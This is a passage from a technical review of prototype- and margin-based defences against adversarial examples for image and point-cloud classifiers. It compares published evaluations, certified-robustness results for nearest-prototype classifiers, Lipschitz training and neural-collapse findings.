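The clean results include an independent test of prototype conformity loss, which lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by almost six points. Its designers had reported a drop of less than one point.

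The results in the attacked columns all come from transferred adversarial images. Mygdalis and Pitas chose this setting because, they argue, it rules out robustness due to masked gradients. It does so only because nobody attacks the defended network directly. The comparison also doesn't include a second ordinary network trained from different random weights, so it doesn't show how much of the 65% comes from the defence and how much from imperfect transfer.

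In another experiment, they used each defended CIFAR-10 network to attack the others. The images made on the ROCC network were the most damaging, reducing accuracy to 64.0% for center loss and 67.2% for HCP. PGD evidently finds useful directions through ROCC's gradients, so a direct attack on ROCC would have been easy to run and probably informative.

### 3D-ANC: simplex prototypes for point clouds

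A point cloud represents an object as a list of points in three dimensions, as a laser scanner might record it. An attacker can shift, add or delete points. In *3D-ANC*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied simplex prototypes to point clouds because ordinary point-cloud networks do a poor job of separating similar shapes, such as desks and tables, even without an attack.

They replace the last layer with simplex weight vectors $w_k$ and train the features to line up with them. For an image-like input $x$ with features $h$, the main loss is

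$$\frac{(w_y \cdot h - s)^2}{2s},$$

where $s$ is the largest value that the inner product can take under fixed limits on the lengths of $w_y$ and $h$. The loss is therefore zero only when $h$ points along $w_y$ at full length. The simplex may rotate during training but can't change shape, which helps with datasets that have ten times as many chairs as bowls. After ten epochs a second loss joins in. It raises the cosine between $h$ and the mean of its own class and lowers the cosine between $h$ and the mean of the nearest other class, with the means recomputed every epoch. Training uses no adversarial examples. Before classifying, the defence also deletes outlying points.

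On ModelNet40, a dataset of 40 kinds of object, the method raised the clean accuracy of the DGCNN network from 88.9% to 90.9% and its average accuracy under five attacks from 27.2% to 80.9%. On ShapeNet, a second dataset, clean accuracy rose by 1.5 points for DGCNN but fell by 1.5 points for a transformer and by 4.5 points for PointNet, an older network.

An attacker can choose the strongest attack, so average accuracy isn't enough to judge a defense. Huang and colleagues ran four more attacks, mostly ones that preserve the object's shape, and DGCNN's accuracy with 3D-ANC ranged from 28.4% to 80.4%. Under the strongest of these attacks, 3D-ANC still provided some benefit, since the undefended network had only 2.5% accuracy. But PointCutMix, an older method that trains on mixtures of two point clouds, reached 41.9% under the same attack. 3D-ANC's lowest accuracy was 53.0% on PointNet and 24.6%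 on the transformer.

Huang and colleagues did not design any of the nine attacks for this defence, and they do not describe an attack that accounts for the deletion of outlying points. Deleting those points alone raised DGCNN's average across five attacks only from 27.2% to 31.4%, so it can't explain the whole gain. It could still undo perturbations that an attacker who accounted for it would place differently.

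### CCAR: a block of coordinates for each class

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, drop the central point altogether. They divide the coordinates of feature space into equal blocks, one per class, and penalise an image for any activity outside its own block. If $O_y$ is the set of coordinates that do not belong to class $y$, the penalty is

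$$L_{\text{CCAR}} = \frac{1}{|O_y|} \sum_{j \in O_y} h_j^2, \qquad h = \phi(x),$$

and the network trains on cross-entropy plus $3L_{\text{CCAR}}$. With the 512 features of a ResNet-18 and 100 classes, each class gets five coordinates, and the penalty suppresses the remaining twelve for everyone. Inside its block a class may take any shape, so the network can keep differences between, say, front and side views of a car. The scheme does need at least one coordinate per class. A ResNet-18 with 512 features could not use it on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, whereas simplex prototypes for 500 classes would fit in 499 dimensions.

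Like center loss, the penalty is lowest when all the features are zero. Cross-entropy keeps the features from collapsing to zero but does not determine their scale.

Samanta and colleagues derive what they call certified robustness. They assume that the features of a clean image lie entirely inside its block and that each class's weight vector $w_k$ lies entirely inside its own. A wrong class then scores zero on a clean image. For a change $\delta$ to turn the label from $y$ to $k$, it must satisfy $(w_k - w_y) \cdot \delta > w_y \cdot h$, and therefore

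$$\lVert \delta \rVert > \frac{w_y \cdot h}{\lVert w_y - w_k \rVert}.$$

This bound is the distance from $h$ to a flat boundary, with the wrong class's score set to zero. Any linear last layer has such a boundary. More importantly, $\delta$ is a change to the features. Without a Lipschitz constant, the bound guarantees nothing about changes to the pixels, so it is not a certificate in the usual sense. A second result shows that random noise in feature space puts only a small share of its energy into any one wrong block, but an attacker can choose a direction that puts much more there.

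The assumptions also hold only loosely. If features stayed in blocks of five, about 99% of the coordinates would be zero for any image. Samanta and colleagues measured about 58% on CIFAR-100 and 28% on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. Training with cross-entropy alone gave 11% and less than 2%, respectively. Their threshold for zero was strict, so many of the coordinates counted as nonzero may have been small.

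CCAR separated classes more clearly in feature space, raising the ratio of between-class to within-class scatter on CIFAR-100 from 0.77 to 2.44. Clean accuracy, measured by training a new linear layer on the frozen features, rose from 74.5% to 75.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 77.6% to 80.6% on ImageNet-100. The largest gains came with wrong training labels. With 90% random labels, CIFAR-100 accuracy was 74.2% with CCAR and 52.7% with cross-entropy. The paper doesn't make clear whether the feature extractor was also trained on the wrong labels or only the new linear layer was. If it was only the linear layer, the test was much easier.

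Samanta and colleagues ran their attacks on ImageNet-100 networks trained with 40% wrong labels and no adversarial examples. CCAR beat cross-entropy under Gaussian noise and single-step FGSM at budgets up to 8/255. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, it did about as well as the undefended network. They conclude that the geometry does not change the network's local curvature enough to resist iterative attacks, but they still list better robustness to adversarial attacks among their contributions.

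This result is the most informative among the methods here because the evaluation included an iterative attack strong enough to contradict the hypothesis behind the method. The penalty separated the classes as intended but did not hinder an attack with 20 gradient steps. Like the earlier losses, the penalty constrains $\phi(x)$ only on clean images, so a small change in the pixels can still strongly activate another class's block.

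### The evaluations compared

The table covers only networks trained without adversarial examples. For each method, it shows the attack that produced the lowest published accuracy, in percent, in the tests described above.

| Method | Data | Attack | Clean | Attacked | Undefended network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-Gravity | CIFAR-10 | C&W, white-box, $c = 0.1$ | 93.0 | 83.2 | 10.4 |
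| GCCS | CIFAR-10 | SPSA, gradient-free, 0.02 | 83.0 or 96.2 (network not stated) | 57 | 20 |
| HCP | CIFAR-10 | PGD, transferred, 0.1 | 93.3 | 60.7 | not reported |
| ROCC | CIFAR-10 | PGD, transferred, 0.1 | 94.5 | 65.1 | not reported |
| 3D-ANC, DGCNN | ModelNet40 | Shape-invariant, white-box | 90.9 | 28.4 | 2.5 |
| CCAR | ImageNet-100 | PGD-20, white-box, 8/255 | 80.6 (trained on correct labels) | about equal to undefended | plotted only |

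The figures for HCP and ROCC in the table come only from transferred images, and CCAR shows an adversarial gain only under a single-step attack. GCCS has gains under a gradient-free attack and under white-box PGD, though the PGD ran for only five steps. Adaptive-Gravity has a large gain under a C&W attack that reduced the undefended network to chance level, but that attack could have been stronger. The PGD and BIM attacks used to test it on CIFAR-10 mostly failed even against the undefended network. 3D-ANC also kept an advantage under a white-box attack that nearly defeated the undefended network, although its own accuracy fell to less than a third of its clean accuracy.

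None of these evaluations includes the minimum test that the 2020 failures suggest, though it would take little work to run. The image classifiers all pick the class with the highest score, so AutoAttack can run on them without modification. For 3D-ANC, a tester could lower $w_y \cdot h - w_j \cdot h$ for each wrong class $j$ in turn, recomputing at every step which points the defence will delete.

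## 2019 to 2026: certificates for nearest-prototype classifiers

The defences described so far keep their prototypes in feature space, and their robustness figures depend on the strength of the attacks used to test them. When the prototypes are images, the nearest-prototype rule provides a certificate that holds against every attack up to a given size and takes very little computation. From 2019 to 2022, researchers worked out how strong these certificates are on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In 2026, Khan and colleagues tried to extend them to prototypes behind a deep feature extractor.

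### Learning vector quantization

Kohonen introduced learning vector quantization (LVQ) in 1988. In *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers* (2018), Saralajew, Rees and colleagues describe it as the supervised counterpart of clustering methods such as k-means. Every prototype is a labelled point in input space, and the classifier gives each input the label of its nearest prototype. A class may have one prototype or hundreds.

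Kohonen's rule for moving the prototypes was a heuristic. In 1995 Sato and Yamada replaced it with gradient descent on a cost function, which gave generalized learning vector quantization (GLVQ). For an image $x$, let $\mu^+$ be the nearest prototype of its own class and $\mu^-$ the nearest prototype of any other class, and let $d^+$ and $d^-$ be the squared distances to them. The cost is

$$q(x) = \frac{d^+ - d^-}{d^+ + d^-}.$$

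It lies between −1 and 1 and is negative exactly when the classifier is right. Without the denominator, training could lower the cost forever by pushing wrong prototypes away. Differentiating gives the two moves that gradient descent makes with a learning rate $\eta$:

$$\mu^+ \leftarrow \mu^+ + \eta\,\frac{4d^-}{(d^+ + d^-)^2}\,(x - \mu^+), \qquad \mu^- \leftarrow \mu^- - \eta\,\frac{4d^+}{(d^+ + d^-)^2}\,(x - \mu^-).$$

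The right prototype moves toward the image, as a centre does in k-means, and the wrong one moves away. The other prototypes stay where they are. If the image is 3 units from the right prototype and 5 from the wrong one, then $d^+ = 9$, $d^- = 25$ and the loss is −0.47. The right prototype moves $0.26\eta$ closer and the wrong one $0.16\eta$ further away.

### The hypothesis margin

The certificate is half the difference between the two plain (not squared) distances:

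$$\rho(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert x - \mu^- \rVert - \lVert x - \mu^+ \rVert\big).$$

Crammer and colleagues introduced this quantity in 2002 as the hypothesis margin, to study how well LVQ generalises. It is the largest distance that every prototype can move, each in its own direction, without changing the label of $x$. Moving the image by $\delta$ has the same effect on the distances between image and prototypes as moving all the prototypes by $-\delta$, so an attacker who moves the image by less than the margin cannot change its label. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann turned this into a formal certificate in 2020, in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*.

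The proof uses the triangle inequality twice. After a change $\delta$, the distance to the right prototype has grown by at most $\lVert \delta \rVert$, and the distance to any wrong prototype $\mu$ has shrunk by at most $\lVert \delta \rVert$:

$$\lVert x + \delta - \mu^+ \rVert \le \lVert x - \mu^+ \rVert + \lVert \delta \rVert, \qquad \lVert x + \delta - \mu \rVert \ge \lVert x - \mu^- \rVert - \lVert \delta \rVert .$$

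The correct prototype is still the nearest as long as the first bound is below the second, that is, when $\lVert \delta \rVert < \rho(x)$. The argument works in any norm, provided the classifier and the perturbation budget use the same one.

In the example with distances 3 and 5, the hypothesis margin is 1, so no perturbation shorter than 1 changes the label. The actual distance to the boundary between the two prototypes depends on where they lie. It is 1 if they are on opposite sides of the image, 1.37 if they are at right angles as seen from the image, and 4 if they are in the same direction. The hypothesis margin is the smallest of these distances because it has to hold in every case. It is never smaller than $D/2 - r$, the margin from the basic geometric argument, because a wrong prototype at distance $D$ from the right one is at least $D - r$ from the image.

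### Attacks on prototypes in pixel space

In *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*, Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019) tested LVQ on MNIST with nine attacks, several of them in more than one norm. No one had yet computed these certificates. The table shows percent accuracy against the most effective attack on each image. In the last column, attacks can change at most 12 pixels.

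| Classifier | Prototypes per class | Clean | $\ell_2$, 1.5 | $\ell_\infty$, 0.3 | 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | – | 99 | 50 | 0 | 73 |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network | – | 99 | 52 | 93 | 1 |
| GLVQ | 128 | 95 | 68 | 5 | 79 |
| Tangent GLVQ | 10 | 97 | 77 | 4 | 85 |
| Matrix GLVQ | 49 | 93 | 3 | 0 | 18 |

Tangent GLVQ replaces each point prototype with a flat 12-dimensional surface, which can follow variations such as the slant of a digit. Tangent GLVQ and plain GLVQ did best under the $\ell_2$ and few-pixel attacks, even though neither used adversarial training. Both failed almost completely under the $\ell_\infty$ attacks, while the adversarially trained network kept 93% accuracy, having been trained against attacks of exactly that size. Successful attacks on the two prototype classifiers often looked like a blend of two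 digits. Using more prototypes per class improved both clean and robust accuracy.

Matrix GLVQ was the weakest of all, and deep networks have a similar problem. It multiplies images and prototypes by a learned matrix before measuring distances, so the matrix acts as a very simple feature extractor. Training still maximises the hypothesis margin, but in the projected space. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that the matrix collapses many directions and relies on a few that separate the classes, so a small change to an image along one of those few is enough to move it across a class boundary.

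They also rescaled the matrix after every training step so that the squares of its entries summed to 1. Such a matrix can't lengthen any vector, so its Lipschitz constant was at most 1. This did not help, because a small Lipschitz constant is useful only relative to the margins between classes, and the projection had shrunk those margins even more than the perturbations.

### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and whose certificate is at least as large as the attack budget. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy under any attack within that budget. The 2020 paper by Saralajew and colleagues reports certified accuracy for GLVQ in two norms, with prototypes trained separately for each.

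With $\ell_\infty$ distances and a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, GLVQ had 96.3% clean accuracy, 79.4% certified accuracy and 83.6% accuracy under PGD, so its true robust accuracy was between 79.4% and 83.6%. On CIFAR-10 at the standard budget of 8/255, certified accuracy was 20.4% and accuracy under PGD was 20.5%, a gap of 0.1 points, but clean accuracy was only 40.7%.

Robustness depended heavily on the training loss. Robust soft LVQ, another classifier in the comparison, also has prototypes in input space but trains them with softmax and cross-entropy, much as convolutional prototype learning does in feature space. It reached 98.3% clean accuracy on MNIST, but PGD at 0.3 reduced its accuracy to zero. Unlike cross-entropy, the GLVQ loss rewards a wide margin in input space.

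The certificates also take very little compute. Randomized smoothing, a certification method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and gives guarantees that hold with high probability, took 15 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image. GLVQ certified the whole test set in that time. Because the margin is available for every new input, a classifier can also refuse any input whose margin is below the budget. This rule catches every attack within the budget that changes the label. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, it also refused about 20% of the unaltered test images.

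In $\ell_2$ the results looked worse. At a budget of 1.58 on MNIST, the hypothesis margin certified only 34.4% of images for a classifier with 95.8% clean accuracy. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, showed that the fault lay mostly with the certificate. With Euclidean distances, the boundary between a right prototype and a wrong one is a flat plane, and the distance to it is

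$$\frac{\lVert x - \mu^- \rVert^2 - \lVert x - \mu^+ \rVert^2}{2\,\lVert \mu^- - \mu^+ \rVert} \;=\; \rho(x)\,\frac{\lVert x - \mu^- \rVert + \lVert x - \mu^+ \rVert}{\lVert \mu^- - \mu^+ \rVert}.$$

This is the formula behind ClusTR's certificate, without the Lipschitz constant. The fraction on the right measures how much the hypothesis margin underestimates robustness. It is large when both prototypes are far from the image but close to each other.

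They then computed the exact size of the smallest successful perturbation. To change the label, an attacker has to bring the image closer to a prototype of a wrong class than to every prototype of the right class, while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. Finding the smallest such change for each wrong-class prototype is a standard convex optimisation problem, and solving enough of these problems to find the exact minimum for one MNIST image took about half a second. For their classifier with 4,000 prototypes, the hypothesis margin averaged 0.39, the distance given by the plane formula averaged 1.86, and the exact distance averaged 1.99.

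The exact calculation raised the certified accuracy of the 2020 GLVQ classifier at a budget of 1.58 from 34.4% to 67.1%, without changing the classifier. At a budget of 1.5, the certified accuracy was 69.7%, close to the 68% accuracy that a similar GLVQ model kept under the 2019 attacks. So those attacks had been reasonably accurate, unlike many attacks on prototypes in feature space.

Voráček and Hein also trained their own prototypes to maximise the plane distance directly, up to a cap that stops a few easy images from dominating. The next table compares certified accuracies, in percent. Its neural networks come from other researchers, and their certificates are lower bounds, so the networks' true robust accuracy may be higher.

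| Dataset, budget | Classifier | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\ell_2$ 1.58 | GLVQ, hypothesis margin | 95.8 | 34.4 |
| | GLVQ, exact | 95.8 | 67.1 |
| | Voráček and Hein's prototypes, exact | 97.3 | 73.0 |
| | Best neural network with a deterministic certificate | 97.0 | 62.8 |
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ 0.3 | GLVQ, improved bound | 96.3 | 80.8 |
| | Voráček and Hein's prototypes | 94.7 | 78.7 |
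| | Best neural network | 98.6 | 93.1 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 36/255 | GLVQ, exact | 48.6 | 41.5 |
| | Voráček and Hein's prototypes, exact | 49.2 | 41.9 |
| | Best neural network with a deterministic certificate | 77.4 | 60.7 |

On MNIST in $\ell_2$, prototypes beat every neural network with a deterministic certificate in the comparison. Randomized smoothing did better at a budget of 1.5, with 81.8%, but that model certified nothing at 2.0, where the prototypes still had 56.1%. When the attacker could choose among three norms, with budgets of 1 in $\ell_1$ (the sum of absolute pixel changes), 0.3 in $\ell_2$ and 0.1 in $\ell_\infty$, the same prototypes had 85.8% accuracy, compared with a certified 79.2% for a neural network designed to resist all three.

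AutoAttack was run on the classifiers that measure distance in $\ell_\infty$, using the negative distance to each class's nearest prototype as its logit. It left GLVQ with 81.0% accuracy at radius 0.3, which is 0.3 percentage points above the certified accuracy. AutoAttack therefore gives a close estimate of true robust accuracy for a prototype classifier in pixel space.

### Why pixel distance suits digits and not photographs

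On CIFAR-10, these classifiers got more than half of the unaltered images wrong. A nearest-prototype rule in pixel space assumes that images of the same class have similar values at the same pixels. This is roughly true of MNIST, where the digits are centred and scaled to the same size on a plain background. But two photographs of dogs may have almost no pixel values in common, and a dog on grass may be closer in pixel space to a horse on grass than to a dog on a sofa. Adding prototypes helps only a little. Voráček and Hein used 800 per class on CIFAR-10 and gained half a point of clean accuracy over GLVQ with 128.

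Size is another obstacle. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, calculate that one prototype per class for ImageNet would take 150 million parameters, compared with 26 million for ResNet-50, a standard deep network. Their alternative lets classes share prototypes and also counts the absence of a feature as evidence. On MNIST, its clean accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 80.5% for a GLVQ classifier with two prototypes per class. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0, its accuracy under AutoAttack was also higher (62.8% compared with 59.6%), but its certified accuracy was lower (15.2% compared with 32.3%), largely because its proof applies the triangle inequality more often and is therefore looser.

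To improve results on photographs, Voráček and Hein measured distance between features instead of pixels. They used LPIPS, which compares features from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel distance does. Their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 80.3%, and they certified 40.5% of images against changes up to a fixed LPIPS distance. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 from earlier work had 9.8% accuracy under attacks limited to the same distance.

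The classifier had almost no robustness to changes in the pixels, though. Attacks of $\ell_\infty$ size 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 reduced its accuracy to 49%, 23% and 2%, and attacks of the standard size, 8/255, reduced it to zero. The certificate was valid for distances between AlexNet's features, but changing the pixels by 8/255 could move those features further than the certificate allowed.

### The composition theorem

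The certificate breaks in the same way for any deep feature extractor $\phi$ that can stretch small changes without limit. Khan and colleagues restore it by combining the margin $\rho$ in feature space with a limit on the stretching near $x$:

**Theorem.** Suppose that moving the features $\phi(x)$ by at most $\rho$ never changes the label of $x$, and that $\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert \le L \lVert x' - x \rVert$ for every image $x'$. Then changing the image $x$ by at most $\rho/L$ never changes its label.

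**Proof.** If $\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \rho/L$, then $\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert \le L \cdot \rho/L = \rho$, so the label stays the same.

For example, if the features of an image have a hypothesis margin of 2 and the network stretches changes to that image at most fourfold, the certified radius is 0.5. Khan and colleagues admit that the theorem is somewhat trivial. Hess and colleagues' bound and ClusTR's certificate had already divided a feature-space distance by $L$ in 2020, but the theorem is more general because it applies to any last layer with a margin and needs $L$ only around the image being certified.

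Training a network to have a smaller $L$ also pulls the features of different classes closer together, which reduces $\rho$. Because the radius is a ratio of $\rho$ to $L$, it grows only if $L$ shrinks by a larger factor than $\rho$ does, and only an experiment can show whether that happens.

### Lipschitz training

Since $L$ is intractable to compute exactly, Khan and colleagues estimate the stretching by sampling. For every training image $x_i$ they draw one neighbour $y_i$ by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each pixel value, and they penalise the network if it moves the features too far:

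$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Lip}} = \sum_i \Big[\, \lVert \phi(x_i) - \phi(y_i) \rVert^2 - L^2 \lVert x_i - y_i \rVert^2 \,\Big]_+ , \qquad y_i \sim \mathcal{N}(x_i, \sigma^2 I).$$

As in the magnet loss, the bracket sets negative values to zero, so pairs within the limit add nothing to the loss. The network trains on cross-entropy plus $\lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{Lip}}$, with new neighbours in every mini-batch. This takes one extra forward pass per mini-batch, which is much less computation than PGD adversarial training needs.

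After this first stage, they freeze the feature extractor and fit one prototype per class with the GLVQ cost. Each prototype starts as a random training image and stays an image, so a user can look at it directly. The network converts it into features whenever the classifier computes a distance.

*Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, an earlier version of the work that Khalid and Paaßen presented as a conference paper in April 2026, used $L = 1$ and tested only FGSM. It found that the combination of GLVQ and Lipschitz training was the most robust on all three datasets. In the extended version, Khan and colleagues report that the attack in their preliminary experiments with $L = 1$ had mistakenly included the Lipschitz loss in its objective, which made the networks look much more robust than they were. They also found that the penalty is practically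 inactive when $L$ is about 0.7 or higher, because ordinary training already keeps random neighbours that close together. The April figures probably came from those experiments. If so, they provide little evidence about Lipschitz training.

The experiments in the extended version used $L = 0.032$ and $\lambda = 10$, with $\sigma = 0.1$ on MNIST and 0.03 elsewhere. Lowering $L$ to zero made almost no difference to training, so at $L = 0.032$ the loss works much like a plain penalty on any movement of the features under noise.

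### Three last layers, two feature extractors

Khan and colleagues compared three last layers on the same frozen features: an ordinary linear layer, a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest margin, and GLVQ. They repeated the comparison with ordinary and Lipschitz-trained features. The third dataset, Imagenette, contains photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, which they resized to 64 by 64 pixels. The table gives clean accuracy in percent, averaged over five train-test splits.

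| Last layer | Features | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Ordinary | 98.2 | 79.0 | 73.2 |
| SVM | Ordinary | 98.3 | 78.8 | 78.1 |
| GLVQ | Ordinary | 97.8 | 79.2 | 76.4 |
| Linear | Lipschitz | 98.4 | 76.3 | 65.2 |
| SVM | Lipschitz | 98.5 | 76.8 | 68.4 |
| GLVQ | Lipschitz | 98.1 | 76.5 | 67.2 |

The choice of last layer hardly affected clean accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Lipschitz training did not reduce clean accuracy on MNIST, but it lowered GLVQ's by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 on Imagenette, partly because the networks learned more slowly and were trained for only 50 epochs. The baseline accuracies are low because the networks had only two or three convolutional layers. On CIFAR-10 they are well below even the 87.3% of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network.

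On MNIST the combination clearly helped. Lipschitz-GLVQ kept 53% accuracy under PGD at 0.20, while all three last layers on ordinary features fell to almost zero. The C&W attack needed an average $\ell_2$ change of 2.93 to fool Lipschitz-GLVQ, compared with 1.57 for GLVQ with ordinary features. Lipschitz training raised the average change needed for the linear layer and the SVM from 0.91 to 1.79.

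The much simpler GLVQ classifier of 2020, which measures $\ell_\infty$ distances between raw pixels, is more robust still. It has a certified accuracy of about 80% against any attack at 0.3, and a clean accuracy of 96.3%. On MNIST, the deep feature extractor therefore raised clean accuracy by less than two points and made the classifier considerably less robust.

Lipschitz training helped little on photographs, which need a deep extractor. On CIFAR-10, Lipschitz-GLVQ did best of the six under PGD, but the average C&W distance was 0.194 both with and without Lipschitz training. The theorem is about $\ell_2$ distance, so the C&W distance should have increased if the training had improved the ratio of margin to stretching. An average of 0.194 is also well below the standard $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.

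On Imagenette, the C&W distance rose from 0.387 to 0.414, which is within the variation between splits. The attack was also unstable, since its result for the ordinary linear classifier was 0.36 in one run and 0.46 in another. The SVM with Lipschitz features did best under PGD, and Lipschitz-GLVQ did best under FGSM at the largest budget (17/255), with 10.8%.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the last layer mattered more than the Lipschitz loss. GLVQ with ordinary features already resisted attacks better than the linear layer and the SVM in most of their tests. They can't explain why the SVM gained so much less than GLVQ from Lipschitz training, since both maximise a margin and the theorem applies equally to both.

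The attack on GLVQ had a sound objective, the GLVQ cost, which is positive exactly when a wrong prototype is nearer than the right one. It therefore avoids the flaw in Pang and colleagues' untargeted attack on MMC. But PGD ran from a single random start, and nobody has run AutoAttack on these networks. Khan and colleagues name both as limitations. The attacks on the linear layer and the SVM maximised cross-entropy instead, so small differences in measured robustness between last layers may partly reflect the attacks.

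### How far the networks were from a certificate

None of these robustness figures is certified. At the end of training, 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST, 55% on Imagenette and 95% on CIFAR-10 still broke the constraint. On CIFAR-10 the network stretched the sampled changes by an average factor of 0.081, about two and a half times the target of 0.032. A heavier penalty improves compliance but costs accuracy:

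| Dataset | Pairs in violation, $\lambda = 10$ | Clean accuracy, $\lambda = 10$ | Pairs in violation, $\lambda = 100$ | Clean accuracy, $\lambda = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25% | 98.3% | 4% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 75.5% | 40% | 67.0% |
| Imagenette | 55% | 66.5% | 13% | 30.7% |

Even a violation rate of zero would not have produced a certificate, because the loss checks random directions and an attacker picks the worst one. A short calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the $m$ features with respect to the $n$ pixel values, and let $s$ be the most that it stretches any direction. Over random directions, the average squared stretch is the sum of the squared entries of $J$ divided by $n$. That sum is at most $m s^2$, because $J$ has no more than $m$ independent directions in which it stretches anything at all. It follows that

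$$s \;\ge\; \sqrt{n/m} \,\times\, \text{(average stretch over random directions)}.$$

On CIFAR-10, with 3,072 pixel values and 64 features, the factor is 6.9. If the network is roughly linear at the scale of the noise, its average stretch of 0.081 implies a stretch of at least 0.56 in some direction, or 17 times the target. On MNIST, the average of 0.028 was below the target, but under the same assumption the stretch in the worst direction is at least 0.20, about six times the target. The true values could be several times higher.

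A valid certificate needs an upper bound on $L$ that holds in every direction, and some researchers compute one from the network's weights during training. Voráček and Hein's comparison on CIFAR-10 includes two networks trained this way, both from 2021 and both with ordinary last layers. They had about 77% clean accuracy and certified 58.4% and 60.7% of images at an $\ell_2$ budget of 36/255. That budget is less than a third of the standard 0.5, but the guarantee applies to pixels. Prototypes in pixel space certified only about 42% of images at the same budget. Khan and colleagues did not combine GLVQ with such a bound, although their theorem would then give a valid certificate.

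## 2020 to 2026: what the geometry of trained networks shows

Ordinary training often produces the compact, well-separated classes that the losses described so far were designed to create. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks from three families of architecture on seven image datasets, and continued long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images. During this time the cross-entropy kept falling, because a network can always become more confident, and the features settled into a very regular pattern, which the paper named neural collapse.

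### Neural collapse

The pattern has four properties, which become more exact as training continues:

1. The features of each class shrink toward the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the mean of all features, become equally long and equally far apart. This is the simplex arrangement that fixed-prototype losses impose.
3. The weight vectors of the last layer line up with the class means, up to a common scale.
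4. The network's decisions come to match the nearest-prototype rule, with the class means as prototypes.

To track the first property, Papyan and colleagues compare the spread within classes with the spread between them. Let $m$ be the mean of all features, and define

$$\Sigma_W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(\phi(x_i) - \mu_{y_i}\big)\big(\phi(x_i) - \mu_{y_i}\big)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\mu_k - m)(\mu_k - m)^\top .$$

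The measure is $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^\dagger)/K$, where $\Sigma_B^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $\Sigma_B$. The pseudoinverse inverts $\Sigma_B$ only in the directions in which the class means differ. Multiplying all the features by ten does not change the measure. For ten classes in a perfect simplex, a value of 0.01 means that features deviate from their class mean by about 3.5% of its length in each of the nine directions that separate the classes.

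A simpler ratio, the total variance within classes divided by the total variance between them, counts spread in every direction, including those the previous measure ignores. Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026), in *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, prefer it because it takes little enough computation to measure for every layer after every epoch.

Papyan and colleagues proved that the last two properties follow from the first two if the last layer is the best one for the given features, meaning that it has either the smallest squared error or the widest margin. The weights are then $w_k = \alpha(\mu_k - m)$ for some constant $\alpha$. Apart from a term that is the same for every class, the score of class $k$ is

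$$\alpha\,(\mu_k - m)\cdot(\phi(x) - m).$$

The vectors $\mu_k - m$ all have the same length, so the class with the highest score is the one with the nearest mean. This follows from the same expansion of squares that Hess and colleagues used. They proved that every softmax layer has a set of prototypes. These need not be the class means, but in a collapsed network they can be.

The fourth property also appeared on test images, where the nearest-mean rule and the network agreed more often as training went on. This suggests even more strongly that the 21.6% accuracy the ClusTR paper reported for k-means centres on an ordinary ResNet18 resulted from how the clustering was set up.

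Networks tend to collapse, but how far they do so depends on how long they are trained. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse on two image and two text datasets within the usual number of training steps. The tight clusters also appear mainly in the training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) found that a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse on test images. It also describes settings in which more collapse on the training data accompanied worse performance on test data.

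### Collapsed networks under attack

An ordinary network that has trained for long enough therefore comes close to the geometry that MMC imposes, yet ordinary networks have no robustness at the standard budgets. (Samanta and colleagues call CCAR's departure from the simplex crucial for robustness, but their networks did no better than ordinary ones under PGD.)

Papyan and colleagues nevertheless listed adversarial robustness among the benefits of collapse. They ran DeepFool on 100 test images per network and divided the length of each perturbation by the length of the image. Between the first epoch without training errors and the last epoch, this ratio rose by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245 across combinations of dataset and architecture. The mean is about ten times the median, so a few combinations account for most of the gain. A larger average distance to the boundary also doesn't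 guarantee that the network will classify any given image correctly under an attack of a fixed size.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, attacked collapsed networks. They trained a VGG and a ResNet18 for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, three times each. In their main experiments, they attacked the training images with ten-step PGD at 8/255, and the networks misclassified every CIFAR-10 image. The features of the training images had collapsed, so a failure to collapse on test images cannot explain the result.

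Su and colleagues found that adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to every pixel value barely changed the clusters. On a CIFAR-10 image, such noise has a typical $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, the same as the longest perturbation that the $\ell_\infty$ budget allows, so the damage from adversarial perturbations came from their direction rather than their size.

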